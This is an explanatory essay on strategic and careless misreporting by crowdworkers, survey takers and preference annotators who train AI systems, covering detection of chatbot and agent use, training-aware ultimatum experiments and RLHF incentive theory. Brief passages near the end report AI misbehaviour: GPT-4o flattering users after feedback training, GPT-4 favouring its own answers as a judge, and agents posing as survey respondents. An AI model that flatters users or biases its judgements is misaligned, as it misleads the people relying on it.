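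Researchers can remove much of the incentive to lie by hiding what they are looking for. If they choose participants using answers that workers gave in earlier studies, before anyone knew which answers would qualify, misrepresentation falls to nearly zero. This confirms that most false claims are deliberate, because careless workers would give wrong answers whether or not they knew which answer qualified.

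### Gold questions and multiple accounts

After admitting a worker, an employer may check her accuracy with gold questions, tasks whose answers the employer already knows. In theory, she can't tell them apart from the real tasks, so she has to take care with all of them. Gold questions are a good defence against random clicking, but employers tend to reuse a limited set because establishing the right answers costs money. Experienced workers may recognise the repeats, and workers who talk online can share what they have noticed.

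Suppose one task in ten is a gold question, and a worker recognises all of them. She answers the gold questions carefully and gets 95 percent right. She guesses on the other tasks, which are yes-or-no questions, and gets 50 percent right. The employer sees a 95 percent accuracy rate and keeps hiring her. She answers the gold questions honestly, but she does so to get paid for guessing on the rest.

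Gold questions can do little to stop workers from steering results in a particular direction, because such workers would have every reason to answer them correctly. They also require a right answer, so they can't be used for questions such as which of two poems is better.

Platforms also let employers refuse workers whose past work was often rejected. Gao and colleagues, for example, admitted only people with an approval rate above 95 percent on at least 100 tasks. This filter depends on earlier employers having checked the work, because an employer who approves everything makes careless workers look reliable.

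A person with several accounts can get round such exclusions and take the same study more than once. Amazon forbids this, but around 2012 it was possible, though tedious. The usual motive is presumably to earn more, so this too would be lying for pay. The researcher makes extra payments and also counts the same person's opinions several times. If workers are paid for agreeing with each other, someone with two accounts could earn more by giving the same answer from both. A worker who wanted to steer a result could also use several accounts to gain influence, but there is no good evidence of how many people have done so.

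### Workers who ask a chatbot

Since late 2022, workers have been able to avoid effort by pasting a question into a chatbot and submitting its answer. This is usually a form of carelessness, since the worker doesn't form her own judgement, but if she knows the employer has forbidden it, she is also lying for pay.

The best-known early estimate of language model use by crowdworkers comes from Veselovsky and colleagues, who in 2023 asked Mechanical Turk workers to summarise scientific text. They estimated from keystrokes and a text classifier that 33 to 46 percent had used a model. Chatbots summarise text well, so workers were unusually tempted to use one for this task.

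In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) tested a more typical survey, with multiple-choice and open questions about privacy and drones. They recruited 250 people in July and August 2025 and recorded their typing, pasting and switching between browser tabs. Suspected use of language models ranged from under 10 percent on Prolific to over 80 percent on Mechanical Turk. They found no AI use among the 50 Prolific workers they asked not to use it. Disabling copy and paste on Mechanical Turk lowered the quality of the answers. The exact percentages are uncertain because the groups were small and nobody knew for certain who had used a chatbot, but the gap between the platforms is too wide to be explained by these limitations.

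The best measurement of AI use comes from *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026). The researchers obtained the ChatGPT histories and Prolific records of 408 workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly, so they didn't have to guess from the answers. They looked for conversations that took place while a worker was completing a study and checked whether ChatGPT had supplied or helped with an answer. The data covered 712,930 submissions from December 2022 to February 2026.

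ChatGPT had helped with only 7,100 of these, or 1.0 percent, and the rate didn't rise over more than three years. Yet 68 percent of the workers had used it at least once, which is possible because they averaged about 1,750 submissions each. If everyone had made that many and used ChatGPT at random in one submission out of 1,500, about 69 percent would have used it at least once. A survey that asks workers whether they have ever used AI therefore gives little idea of how much of the data is affected.

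The 21 heaviest users, 5 percent of the group, made 64 percent of the assisted submissions, more than 200 each. The other 387 workers averaged fewer than seven. Without the heaviest users, the overall rate would have been 0.4 percent.

| What ChatGPT supplied | Share of assisted submissions |
|---|---|
| Attitudes, preferences, evaluations and other personal responses | 55.1% |
| Knowledge, comprehension or reasoning | 52.2% |
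| Creative work | 11.9% |

The shares add up to more than 100 percent because a submission could contain several kinds of response. More than half of the assisted submissions included a chatbot's answer to a question about the worker's own views or judgement. These workers ran almost no financial risk, because researchers approved 99.6 percent of the assisted submissions, about the same as for the rest. Researchers also paid for all 60 assisted submissions to studies whose instructions were known to prohibit AI.

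The 1 percent rate could be too low, because three quarters of the workers also used other AI services, which Sehgal and colleagues couldn't see. It could also be too high for Prolific as a whole, since everyone in the group used ChatGPT regularly. The rate applies only to Prolific, and if the figure of over 80 percent for Mechanical Turk is even roughly right, an employer's choice of platform matters far more than any general estimate for crowdworkers.

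Workers also seem to under-report their use of AI. Sehgal and colleagues surveyed another 2,500 people on Prolific, and 11 percent of those they asked directly said they had used AI to help complete a study. Others took a list experiment, which hides individual answers. Each person sees a list of statements and says only how many are true. Only some lists include the statement about AI, and the difference in average count between the groups estimates the share of people it applies to. That estimate was 14 percent, not significantly higher than the direct answer. But about 63 percent of the people surveyed used ChatGPT at least weekly, and if 68 percent of those had used it on a study, as in the observed group, the true figure would be at least 43 percent. This calculation is rough, because the observed workers may have completed more studies than the average respondent and some respondents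 may have forgotten a single use. It still suggests that asking workers, even anonymously, misses much of their AI use.

### The limits of detection

Without chat histories, researchers have to infer the use of AI from the answers. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers in language technology and related fields, of whom 44 percent said they had seen AI use in their crowdsourced data. Respondents most often looked for a distinctive writing style and unusually fast answers. Both signs can mislead, because some people write stiltedly without AI and someone who rushes through a survey may just be careless. In the data from Prolific, AI assistance was more common in longer studies, perhaps because workers had more chances to ask for help.

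According to *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026), developers built most AI detectors for long texts, whereas survey answers are short and often fragmentary. Running a detector on answers written before ChatGPT existed can reveal false alarms. *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys* (2025) compared seven surveys and found a significantly higher share of apparently AI-generated answers in those conducted after 2022. This supports the view that AI use rose, but a detector that works for a whole survey may still flag the wrong respondents.

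Pasted text is a better clue, but workers may paste their own notes. Xu and Malkin point out that pasting therefore gives at best an upper limit on assistance. Ratings and multiple-choice answers leave no text to examine, and half of the assisted submissions on Prolific involved such answers. Prolific's optional detector screens only open questions.

AI agents, programs that can operate a web browser, might also complete entire surveys with no person involved. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (2026), by Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues, points out that an agent's ability to pass as human doesn't show that many people are using one. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, the researchers flagged fewer than 1 percent of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but about 16 percent of 400 responses from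 a thirteenth. Prolific funded the research and made the detection tool.

*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* gives much higher figures. Across seven online platforms, 6 to 41 percent of participants failed its tests, compared with 2.4 percent of people tested in person. If the tests caught every agent, and people online failed as rarely as people in person, agents would make up about 4 to 40 percent of participants. The second assumption is doubtful, because someone taking surveys at home while watching television is more likely to fail a test than someone with a researcher in the room. Still, Robinson writes in *The Bots Have Arrived* that CloudResearch has detected fully autonomous agents attempting surveys on its platforms.

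Carelessness remains a large part of the problem. Honest people also fail attention checks, such as an instruction to tick a particular box. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes a dispute over a study that treated such failures as a sign of bots, although people are known to fail at similar rates. NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago, also notes that people who make little effort can trigger the warning signs of fraud. On Mechanical Turk, workers who agree that they talk a lot have also been more likely to agree that they rarely talk. These workers seem to be agreeing with statements they haven't read properly, since they gain nothing by contradicting themselves.

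Careless workers can change a study's results without meaning to. Sehgal and colleagues cite a simulation in which AI assistance in 10 percent of responses reduced the measured effect of an experimental treatment from 0.40 to 0.36 standard deviations, as one would expect if a tenth of the answers were unrelated to the treatment. In another simulation, assistance raised an estimate instead. A chatbot's answers may also favour certain opinions, which can shift an average in one direction. A skewed result alone therefore doesn't show that workers were trying to influence it.

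### Do crowdworkers try to steer results?

There is strong evidence of carelessness among crowdworkers, and experiments and screening questions have repeatedly shown them lying for pay. There is almost no evidence of steering, which most workers have little reason to try. Xu and Malkin observe that people who answer a political or product survey may see their opinions change something, but participants in scientific surveys get only their payment. One worker among a thousand also has little influence on an average.

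But researchers have hardly looked for steering either. In the dice and Halloween experiments, the workers' reports affected only their own pay, so they had no other outcome to steer. The usual quality checks are meant to catch wrong answers, inattention, false identities and AI-generated text. A worker who reads everything, writes her own answers and slants her ratings to suit her politics would pass all of them.

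To detect such a worker, researchers would have to vary what workers think their ratings will decide. They could tell a random half that their ratings will determine, say, which of two charities receives a donation, tell the other half that the ratings are only practice, and pay everyone the same flat fee. A difference between the groups would have to come from what the workers wanted to happen or from greater care when the decision was real. Accuracy on questions with known answers could help separate these explanations. People paid to rate AI answers may have a similar stake if they know their choices will shape a model.

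## Experiments with people who know they are training an AI

Some researchers have come close to running the test missing from the crowdworker studies. They told a random group of people that a computer system would learn from their choices, didn't tell the others this, and compared the two groups' choices. Most participants came from the same online platforms as other crowdworkers. They behaved differently when they thought a system was learning from them, but it is less clear that this counts as misreporting.

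### Turning down money to train an AI

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money with another. If the second player accepts, both receive the proposed amounts, and if she rejects, neither receives anything. Someone who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but people often reject offers of less than about 30 percent of the total.

Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, had workers on Prolific respond to 24 proposals for splitting $10, half from an AI and half from other people. The offers ranged from $1 to $6, and the researchers classed those of $3 or less as unfair. They told 110 participants that their responses would train an AI that they would face in a follow-up session. In every round, these participants saw a picture of a webcam and a reminder that the AI was learning. The 103 people in the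 control group heard nothing about training.

The participants who thought they were training an AI rejected more of the unfair offers (p = 0.01), but no more of the fair ones. They gave up very little money by doing so. Each player's bonus was 5 percent of her earnings from one randomly chosen round. If all six amounts were offered equally often, accepting every offer would earn an average bonus of 17.5 cents, and rejecting every unfair one would reduce it by 5 cents.

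A selfish player might have seen those 5 cents as an investment. The follow-up session paid 15 percent instead of 5, so if her rejections taught the AI to offer $5 instead of $2, she would earn 45 cents more whenever the draw picked one of its offers.

The second experiment therefore added a group who trained an AI that only other people would face. The table shows the difference between each training group and its control group, calculated from the published test statistics.

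| Who would face the AI | People training it | Extra rejection of unfair offers, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| The participant (first experiment) | 110 | 0.36 |
| The participant (second experiment) | 127 | 0.62 |
| Only other people (second experiment) | 107 | 0.69 |

If rejection rates followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.36 standard deviations would mean that the average person training the AI rejected more unfair offers than about 64 percent of the control group, and a difference of 0.69 standard deviations would mean about 75 percent. Participants who would never meet the AI rejected unfair offers as often as those who would (p = 0.69), so people can't have rejected more offers mainly to get better ones for themselves.

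Participants training an AI for others may still have acted out of a less direct self-interest. They may have expected to meet an AI that others had trained, and hoped those people would return the favour. Treiman and colleagues suggest testing this by dropping the follow-up session.

*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) later reported five experiments, each with roughly 200 to 300 participants. Participants again changed their behaviour to train the AI to make fair proposals, whether or not they could benefit from the training.

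### Calculation or habit

The researchers also invited participants back for a second session and told them that no AI would learn from their responses this time. Those who had trained an AI in the first session kept up their changed behaviour. Rejecting $2 to teach an AI makes no sense when there is no AI to teach, so Treiman and colleagues conclude that the behaviour had become a habit. Participants may also have wanted to be consistent, or have come to see low offers as unacceptable after refusing so many. Under any of these explanations, their behaviour in the second session wasn't strategic, though it could have been if they didn't believe that no AI was learning.

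*Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025) reports three later experiments in which training an AI to be fair was unprofitable. The AI learned how to respond to offers instead of how to make them, and participants or other people would make proposals to it in a follow-up session. If a participant accepts $1 out of $10, she earns $1 and teaches the AI to do the same, so she can later offer it $1 and keep $9. If she rejects the offer, she earns nothing and teaches the AI to reject low offers. Participants still rejected unfair offers, which Treiman and colleagues interpret as a sign that they relied more on intuition than deliberation.

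That result counts against deliberate profit-seeking, but a participant might still have decided on principle, after careful thought, that an AI shouldn't put up with unfair treatment. People also reject unfair offers in ordinary ultimatum games, so a rejection alone is weak evidence of how much thought went into it.

WashU Arts & Sciences' *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* reports that the researchers didn't ask participants in the five experiments about their motives. In it, Kool suggests that the experiments may simply have brought out people's natural tendency to reject unfair offers without thinking much about the consequences. The webcam picture in the 2023 experiments could have had this effect, because people who feel watched may behave more as they think they should. A control group that saw the same picture, with a note that researchers were recording the choices,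 would help separate the effect of training an AI from the effect of being observed.

The newest experiments in the series suggest that knowing about the training isn't enough to change behaviour. *Opting In?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2026) let some participants choose whether their data would train an AI for future participants, and whether to read about how the training would work. Most agreed to the training, and most didn't read the information. Those who agreed without reading behaved much like people who knew nothing about any training, while those who read the information rejected more unfair offers. In a second experiment, participants spent about as long reading a detailed notice as a brief one, and it changed their behaviour about as much.

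However, reading may not have caused the difference, because people who choose to read about an AI's training may already care more about what it learns and might have rejected more unfair offers anyway. To rule this out, the researchers would have to decide at random who reads the notice and make sure those people read it.

### When the trainer might suffer too

Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Intergenerational Responsibility*, found a more self-interested pattern with a different game, the dictator game, in which one player divides money and the other has no say. Participants' choices trained an algorithm whose later decisions affected what future participants earned. Knowing this made participants more generous only if the algorithm's future choices could harm the participants themselves. In that case, they chose equal splits more often.

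Participants in the ultimatum experiments changed their behaviour just as much for an AI that only others would face. They may have hoped that other people would do the same for them, which could reconcile this result with the one from the dictator game, because participants in both studies would then have been protecting themselves. The games also appeal to different feelings, because a player who rejects an insulting offer gets to punish the proposer as well as teach the AI, whereas a dictator has nobody to punish and must give up her own money to set a good example. The desire to teach an AI fairness for other people's sake may therefore be weaker than the ultimatum results alone suggest.

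### Listeners who train their own recommendations

Every day, people who use music or video services train the systems that choose their recommendations. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) distinguish naive users, who do whatever they enjoy most at the moment, from strategic users, who choose the behaviour that gives them the most enjoyment in total, including from later recommendations.

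Suppose a user would get 5 units of enjoyment from a cat video. If she watches it, she expects the next ten recommendations to be cat videos too, worth 1 unit each because she will soon tire of them. If she skips it, she expects the next ten to be a mixture of videos worth 2 units each.

- Watching gives her 5 + 10 × 1 = 15 units.
- Skipping gives her 0 + 10 × 2 = 20 units.

The naive user watches the video and the strategic user skips it, although both like it equally. A service that treats skipping as dislike would underestimate how much the strategic user likes the video.

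To test whether people behave this way, Cen and colleagues built a music player and analysed the behaviour of 657 people who used it for two five-minute sessions. They told half of the participants to expect personal recommendations at the end, and the other half that the study was about the musical tastes of the general population. Before the second session, they told some participants that the algorithm would rely more on likes and dislikes, and others that it would rely more on how long they listened to each song. The player actually chose the songs at random throughout, so differences in the music can't explain the results.

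Participants who expected recommendations clicked "like" or "dislike" 3.6 more times on average and skipped three more songs within the first five seconds. Those who heard that likes mattered rated 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 among those who heard that listening time mattered.

The researchers argue that participants weren't just doing what they thought the experimenters wanted. People who expected recommendations also used the player's other controls more, although nobody had mentioned those controls. People who were told only about listening time gave fewer likes and dislikes than participants who were given no such information.

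But one result fits the strategic explanation poorly. If people were trying to improve their own recommendations, information about how the algorithm learned should have mattered most to those who expected to receive recommendations. Cen and colleagues found no clear evidence of this. Participants who wanted to give the researchers usable data would follow the information whether or not they expected recommendations. The response to the promise of recommendations is better evidence of strategy, especially since people who often used music services gave 4.7 extra likes and dislikes, compared with 1.5 among the rest.

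The extra clicks could also be sincere. A listener who usually presses "like" for one in three of the songs she enjoys, and now presses it for all of them, is giving a larger number of sincere reports. The experiment counted likes and dislikes together and had no independent measure of what people enjoyed, so it can't show how many of the extra clicks were false. In the survey afterwards, nearly half of the participants said they behaved strategically on real services. Some described ignoring content they liked so that they wouldn't get too much of it, which hides a preference without stating a false one.

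### Teaching and revealing a preference

People training an AI can choose as they would if it weren't learning from them, or they can choose in order to influence what it does later. For example, a person short of money might accept $2 from an AI and still believe that no AI should offer her so little. If she rejects the $2 because she is training one, her choice is misleading about what she would otherwise accept but truthful about what she thinks an AI should offer. Treiman and colleagues didn't tell participants how the AI would learn from their choices, so participants had to decide for themselves whether to show what they would accept or what they thought an AI should offer.

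By this standard, many of the extra rejections were probably not misreports, unless participants were exaggerating. Suppose a participant thinks $4 is fair but rejects it to push the AI up to $5. Her rejection is a false answer to either question, much like the film rater's 10 for a film she thinks deserves a 7. In the second 2023 experiment, people training an AI did reject $4 offers more often than the control group, although the researchers had classed $4 as fair. They may have been exaggerating, or they may have sincerely held an AI to a higher standard. Researchers could find out by first asking people for the lowest offer an AI ought to make, in a setting where no system learns from the answer, and then checking whether they reject anything above that amount during training.

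People who play differently because they know they are training an AI can change what it learns. Suppose a company trains an AI to propose splits of $10 that earn the AI as much as possible. In ordinary play, 70 percent of people accept $2 and everyone accepts $5. The AI earns an average of 0.7 × $8 = $5.60 by offering $2 and $5.00 by offering $5, so it learns to offer $2. If only 50 percent accept $2 when they know they are training the AI, that offer appears to earn an average of $4.00, and the AI learns to offer $5.

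The company now forecasts its customers' behaviour poorly and earns 60 cents less per game than it could have. The people who trained the AI got what they wanted, because the average person facing it receives $5.00 instead of $1.40. A developer who wants to predict behaviour should treat the shift as an error and collect data from people who aren't thinking about training, but a developer who wants to know how an AI ought to treat people may prefer data from people who are.

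The error may be difficult to correct. If the new behaviour becomes a habit, telling people that the training is over won't restore their ordinary behaviour, so a developer would need to have measured it beforehand or use other people. Consent notices complicate the correction further, because some users read them and others don't. If a fifth of users read the notice and reject 60 percent of low offers, while the rest reject 40 percent, the overall rate is 44 percent, which matches neither group. Treiman and colleagues therefore recommend documenting such shifts and accounting for them.

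Some people who teach an AI are not trying to make it fair. In 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from conversations on Twitter, and withdrew it within 16 hours because users had deliberately taught it to make racist and sexist remarks. Even well-meaning people may teach an AI different things because they disagree about what is fair. Most people agree that a $1 share of $10 is unfair, but they disagree about whether a donated kidney should go to the youngest patient, the most urgently ill or the one who has waited longest.

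People who object to the training altogether may stop supplying data. *Strategic Behavior and AI Training Data* (2024) examined Unsplash, a stock-photo website that released 25,000 images for AI research in 2020. Photographers whose work was in the release became more likely to leave the site and uploaded fewer new pictures, which made the data less complete but not false.

### How paid annotation differs

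An annotator who compares two answers from a language model is already judging what the model should do. She doesn't have to turn down money to express that judgement, and the result usually affects her less than a listener's recommendations affect the listener. Choosing an answer to teach the model is therefore much closer to reporting her real judgement than it is in those cases. If she would enjoy reading a flattering answer but chooses the blunter one because she thinks a model should be honest, she is doing what the developer asked, provided the instructions ask which answer is better and not which one she enjoys more.

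Exaggerating could be easier for an annotator than for a player in the ultimatum game, who loses a few cents when she rejects an offer she considers fair. An annotator on a fixed fee loses nothing by choosing the answer she thinks is worse, unless someone checks. But she has less reason to do so, because most comparisons involve nothing like an insulting offer, and few people care what an AI learns about tasks such as formatting a spreadsheet.

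Annotators also generally know from the start that they are training a model, so their data contain no uninformed group for comparison. A developer could create one by randomly selecting half of the annotators and telling them, truthfully, that their comparisons will only be used to evaluate a finished model. If the two halves disagreed mainly on contested subjects, such as politics, that would suggest that the chance to shape a model had affected annotators' choices.

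## How likely strategic misreporting is among preference annotators

Theorists have worked out when an annotator who cares how a model discusses immigration, for example, could get a model she likes better by misreporting her preferences. Any estimate of how often annotators do this has to start with what they could gain or lose by it in their actual jobs.

### The theorists' case

A proof in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, by Kleine Buening and colleagues, uses only two annotators. The first cares only about how detailed a model's answers are, and the second only about how friendly they are. The developer can train the model to use style A, which is fairly detailed and fairly friendly, or style B, which is more detailed but not friendly at all. The developer picks the style with the higher total value to the two annotators.

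| | Style A | Style B |
|---|---|---|
| Value to the first annotator | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Value to the second annotator | 0.5 | 0 |
| Total if both are honest | 1 | 0.75 |
| Value the first annotator claims if she misreports | 0 | 0.75 |
| Total if she misreports | 0.5 | 0.75 |

The first annotator pretends to dislike friendliness as much as she likes detail. Style B then wins, so she gains 0.25 and the second annotator loses 0.5. In the worst case, a single strategic annotator can make the model almost worthless to the whole group by exaggerating her view of a feature that doesn't matter to anyone.

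Kleine Buening and colleagues show that a training method that removes any incentive to misreport may give k annotators only 1/k of the average benefit they could have had. They use the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, according to which voters can manipulate almost any rule for choosing among three or more options unless one voter decides everything. Under some extra assumptions, a method that uses the median of the annotators' preferences instead of the average does better. The film rater who writes 10 instead of 7 raises the average from 5 to 6 but leaves the median at 4. A small incentive to misreport remains because the developer has to estimate each person's preferences from a limited number of comparisons.

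*How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) points out that the theorem doesn't show how difficult manipulation is in practice. In the example, the first annotator has to know what the second will report and which styles the developer is considering. Someone who labels a few dozen comparisons for an online platform knows neither.

How much annotators can exaggerate also depends on the format of the question. In the standard model of preference data, a person who slightly prefers an answer might choose it 60 percent of the time, and one who strongly prefers it 95 percent. The first person can exaggerate by choosing it every time. But annotators who already choose their favourite every time can only misreport which answer they prefer, not how strongly they prefer it. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) shows that when annotators choose this way,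 the usual training method approaches a rule that they can't gain from manipulating. Developers who ask whether one answer is "slightly better" or "much better" let annotators exaggerate again.

*Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (2024) considers groups that each submit a complete reward model. Without payments that depend on the reports, a group usually gains by understating how much it likes some outputs, so that training favours the ones it likes more.

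None of these papers reports a case of an annotator misreporting strategically. Kleine Buening and colleagues give only a hypothetical example, in which annotators misreport to reinforce narratives they favour. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* offers only a comparison with users who adapt their posts to get past a moderation filter. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) cites real misreporting, but by weather forecasters who overstate the chance of rain and Mechanical Turk workers who lie on screening questions, not by people comparing AI answers. The workers were lying for pay, and the forecasters may have found that the public is more forgiving when forecast rain doesn't come than when it rains unexpectedly.

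Hao and Duan's own model is about a motive that annotators are more likely to have, the wish to be rated as reliable. Platforms often estimate a worker's reliability from how well she agrees with others. Suppose three workers judge whether a road is congested, and the platform assumes that each is right 70 percent of the time. The other two say yes. If she also says yes, the platform calculates a 93 percent chance that she is right. If she says no, it calculates 30 percent. Even if she has just driven down the road and found it empty, saying yes protects her reliability rating. Hao and Duan propose checking reports later against road sensors, but there is no comparable way to check a judgment about which of two poems is better.

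Other papers use "strategic" to describe annotators who save effort. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) models an annotator who chooses how carefully to work when the company can't directly observe her care. Annotators may legitimately disagree, and the finished model's performance reveals very little about any one of them. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) studies a company that checks a sample of the work and pays a bonus if it passes. Because the annotator adjusts her effort to the test, extra checking helps slowly. Quadrupling the sample reduces the relevant error by a little more than half, whereas in ordinary statistical testing the error would shrink exponentially. These papers study low-effort answering, which is the more likely problem, but they provide no evidence that anyone tries to steer a model.

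### How companies collect preference data

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), from the chip maker NVIDIA, is one of the best-documented recent collections of human preferences. More than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions compared pairs of answers, producing about 40,000 usable comparisons. Two contractors, Scale AI and Translated, recruited and managed the annotators. Those who judged science questions needed a relevant degree, and those who judged code needed experience as software engineers. Three to five people judged each pair on a scale from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero. They also justified each choice in a sentence or two, and NVIDIA prohibited them from using language models.

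NVIDIA then kept only the three judgements of each pair that agreed most, and dropped the pair if those three differed by more than two points. The remaining judgements had a weighted kappa of 0.89 (1 is perfect agreement), which Wang and colleagues attribute partly to the filtering. The figure therefore shows little about how much the annotators originally disagreed, or why.

Other projects are designed to capture disagreement. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) asked 3,603 people in five countries for their own opinions instead of having them apply a common standard. The median annotator made 67 comparisons.

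*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes annotators who stand in for a model's designers, those who give evidence about facts or public opinion, and those who have some authority to decide how the model should behave. Whether a choice is sincere depends on which of these roles the company has asked the annotator to fill. Suppose an annotator finds a joke harmless but knows that company policy forbids it. Rejecting the joke is sincere if the company asked which answer fits its policy, but it is strategic misreporting if the company asked for her own opinion and she rejects the joke to keep her job. Coyne argues that checks on agreement are out of place when annotators represent a varied public. Such checks may also teach people with unusual opinions to hide them.

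*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) paid Prolific workers $12 an hour to label quotations and admitted only people with approval ratings of at least 95 percent. A worker with six rejections in 100 tasks would fall below that threshold.

Google's contracted raters have earned more, starting at $16 an hour for general raters and $21 for "super raters" with specialist knowledge. These figures come from an investigation by the journalist Varsha Bansal, which Casilli (2025) reproduces in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*. Bansal interviewed ten current and former employees of the contractor GlobalLogic. One rater said her time limit had fallen from 30 minutes to 15 for a task that involved reading and fact-checking about 500 words per response. A super rater said his employer had told him to check answers on astrophysics and mathematics, which he knew nothing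 about.

GlobalLogic gave the same cases to several raters and held meetings when they disagreed. One rater told Bansal that in practice "the more domineering of the two bullied the other into changing their answers". If that is accurate, the bullied rater submitted a rating she didn't believe in, to end an argument or avoid trouble at work. This is the closest thing in this material to an observed strategic misreport by an annotator. However, the account comes from one anonymous rater, and some of her colleagues may have changed their answers because the other rater convinced them.

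A larger failure at Scale AI involved another motive. Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* summarises a 2025 *Inc.* investigation into the company's work for Google between March 2023 and April 2024. Internal documents described contributors who submitted gibberish, false information and text from ChatGPT. Many got paid anyway, and some whom Scale AI removed came back by disguising their location. The work was meant for experts, but a former manager said nobody checked contributors' degrees. A spokesperson said the story contained many inaccuracies and that the company had safeguards to remove spam before anything reached customers.

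The spammers were careless or lying to get paid. Nothing in the account suggests they cared what Google's model learned, and gibberish would be a poor way to teach it anything specific.

AI models have taken over some of the judging. Wang and colleagues list two public datasets from 2023, UltraFeedback and Nectar, in which GPT-4 made the choices. GPT-4 isn't paid, so it has no wages to protect, but it tends to favor its own answers. Large errors can also occur without any motive. A scoring bug in UltraFeedback affected which answer counted as better in nearly half of the examples, and people found it only months after the release, by inspecting the data by hand. In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists even though they had the strongest models. Companies seldom publish how they divide the work between people and AI, so AI's overall share is unclear.

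### One label among 100,000

Suppose a developer collects 100,000 comparisons between short and long answers, and annotators choose the short answer in 60,000 of them. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the fitted gap between the two scores is ln(60,000/40,000), or 0.405. If an annotator who prefers the short answer in one comparison chooses the long one, the gap shrinks by about 0.00004. Closing the gap would take 10,000 false choices, or 500 hours of work at three minutes each.

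Suppose this annotator would pay $1,000 for a model with no preference for short answers. If every false choice contributes equally, each is worth 10 cents to her. If the platform removed her, she would lose 80 hours of work at $12 an hour, or $960.

- If a false choice has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting her removed, it costs her 96 cents on average, nearly ten times what it is worth.
- If the chance is less than about 1 in 9,600, the false choice pays.

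In a comparison with no right answer, her chance of getting caught may well be that low. She therefore stays honest mainly because she would gain so little by misreporting, rather than because she might lose pay. Most people wouldn't pay even $1 to change how long a chatbot's answers are.

An annotator gains more from carelessness than from strategic misreporting. If the platform pays 60 cents per comparison and she guesses after one minute instead of reading for three, she saves two minutes, worth 40 cents at her hourly rate. She gets that benefit immediately, whatever the other annotators do and whether or not she cares about the model.

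### Motives in four groups

The people who judge AI outputs have different things at stake. The table gives a rough judgement of how strongly each of the four motives for misreporting applies to them.

| | Harm a rival | Help an ally | Earn more or keep the job | Move the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid crowdworkers | Almost absent | Almost absent | Strong | Weak, except on contested subjects |
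| Contracted experts | Weak, but present where they assess colleagues | Weak | Strong | Weak to moderate |
| Ordinary users | Almost absent | Almost absent | Absent | Weak, mostly to improve their own answers |
| Leaderboard voters | Strong for a few | Strong for a few | Absent, unless someone pays them | Strong for a few |

Crowdworkers rarely know which company will use their answers, and one answer among 100,000 has almost no effect. Their pay depends on passing quality checks. The usual checks would miss a worker who slanted only her political answers, but most crowdworkers have very little reason to do this. They are much more likely to answer carelessly or, if the platform rewards agreement, to guess what others will say.

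A contracted expert has more influence over each item, since only a few people may be qualified to judge it. She may also know whose model she is training. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* reports that some instruction manuals Scale AI left exposed still carried Google's branding. But her employer knows who she is and can compare her ratings with her colleagues', so a persistent slant is easier to notice than on an anonymous platform. If she loses the job, she may lose most of her income.

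Experts also compete with AI for their jobs, which crowdworkers usually don't. Slashdot cites a WIRED report that GlobalLogic seemed to be using its raters to train an AI system that could rate answers in their place. A rater who believed this would have a reason to train it badly. But her employer can use her ratings to decide whom to lay off first, so poor work would put her job at risk before it delayed the AI system. According to Bansal, GlobalLogic's rating staff had shrunk from almost 2,000 super raters at its height to about 1,500 raters of both kinds. Under these conditions, raters who assess each other's work are in much the same position as the Chinese employees who competed for promotion.

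Google told The Guardian that ratings are one of many measures of how well its systems work and "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". If that is right, its raters can do little to influence the models by misreporting. But GlobalLogic's ratings may still affect the models indirectly if they train an automatic rater.

Ordinary users aren't paid, but they have a small personal stake in the answers they will get later. Like the listeners who expected personal recommendations, some may click "thumbs down" on an answer they enjoyed because they want fewer like it. A company can't easily detect this, and *Users as Annotators* (2025) notes that contracts, performance tests and gold questions aren't feasible for anonymous users. It proposes showing each user answers from a stronger and a weaker model, and giving more weight to people who prefer the stronger one. This would filter out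 random clicking, but a user who wanted to steer the model could vote honestly on most questions and falsely on the few she cared about. The method might also discount people who sincerely like the weaker model's style.

Users' sincere votes can do more damage than their false ones. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to the signals it used to train GPT-4o. Together with other changes in the same update, this probably made the model flatter users and validate their doubts and anger. OpenAI began withdrawing the update four days after starting its release, and explained that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. The model became worse even though users who rewarded flattery because they liked it were voting sincerely.

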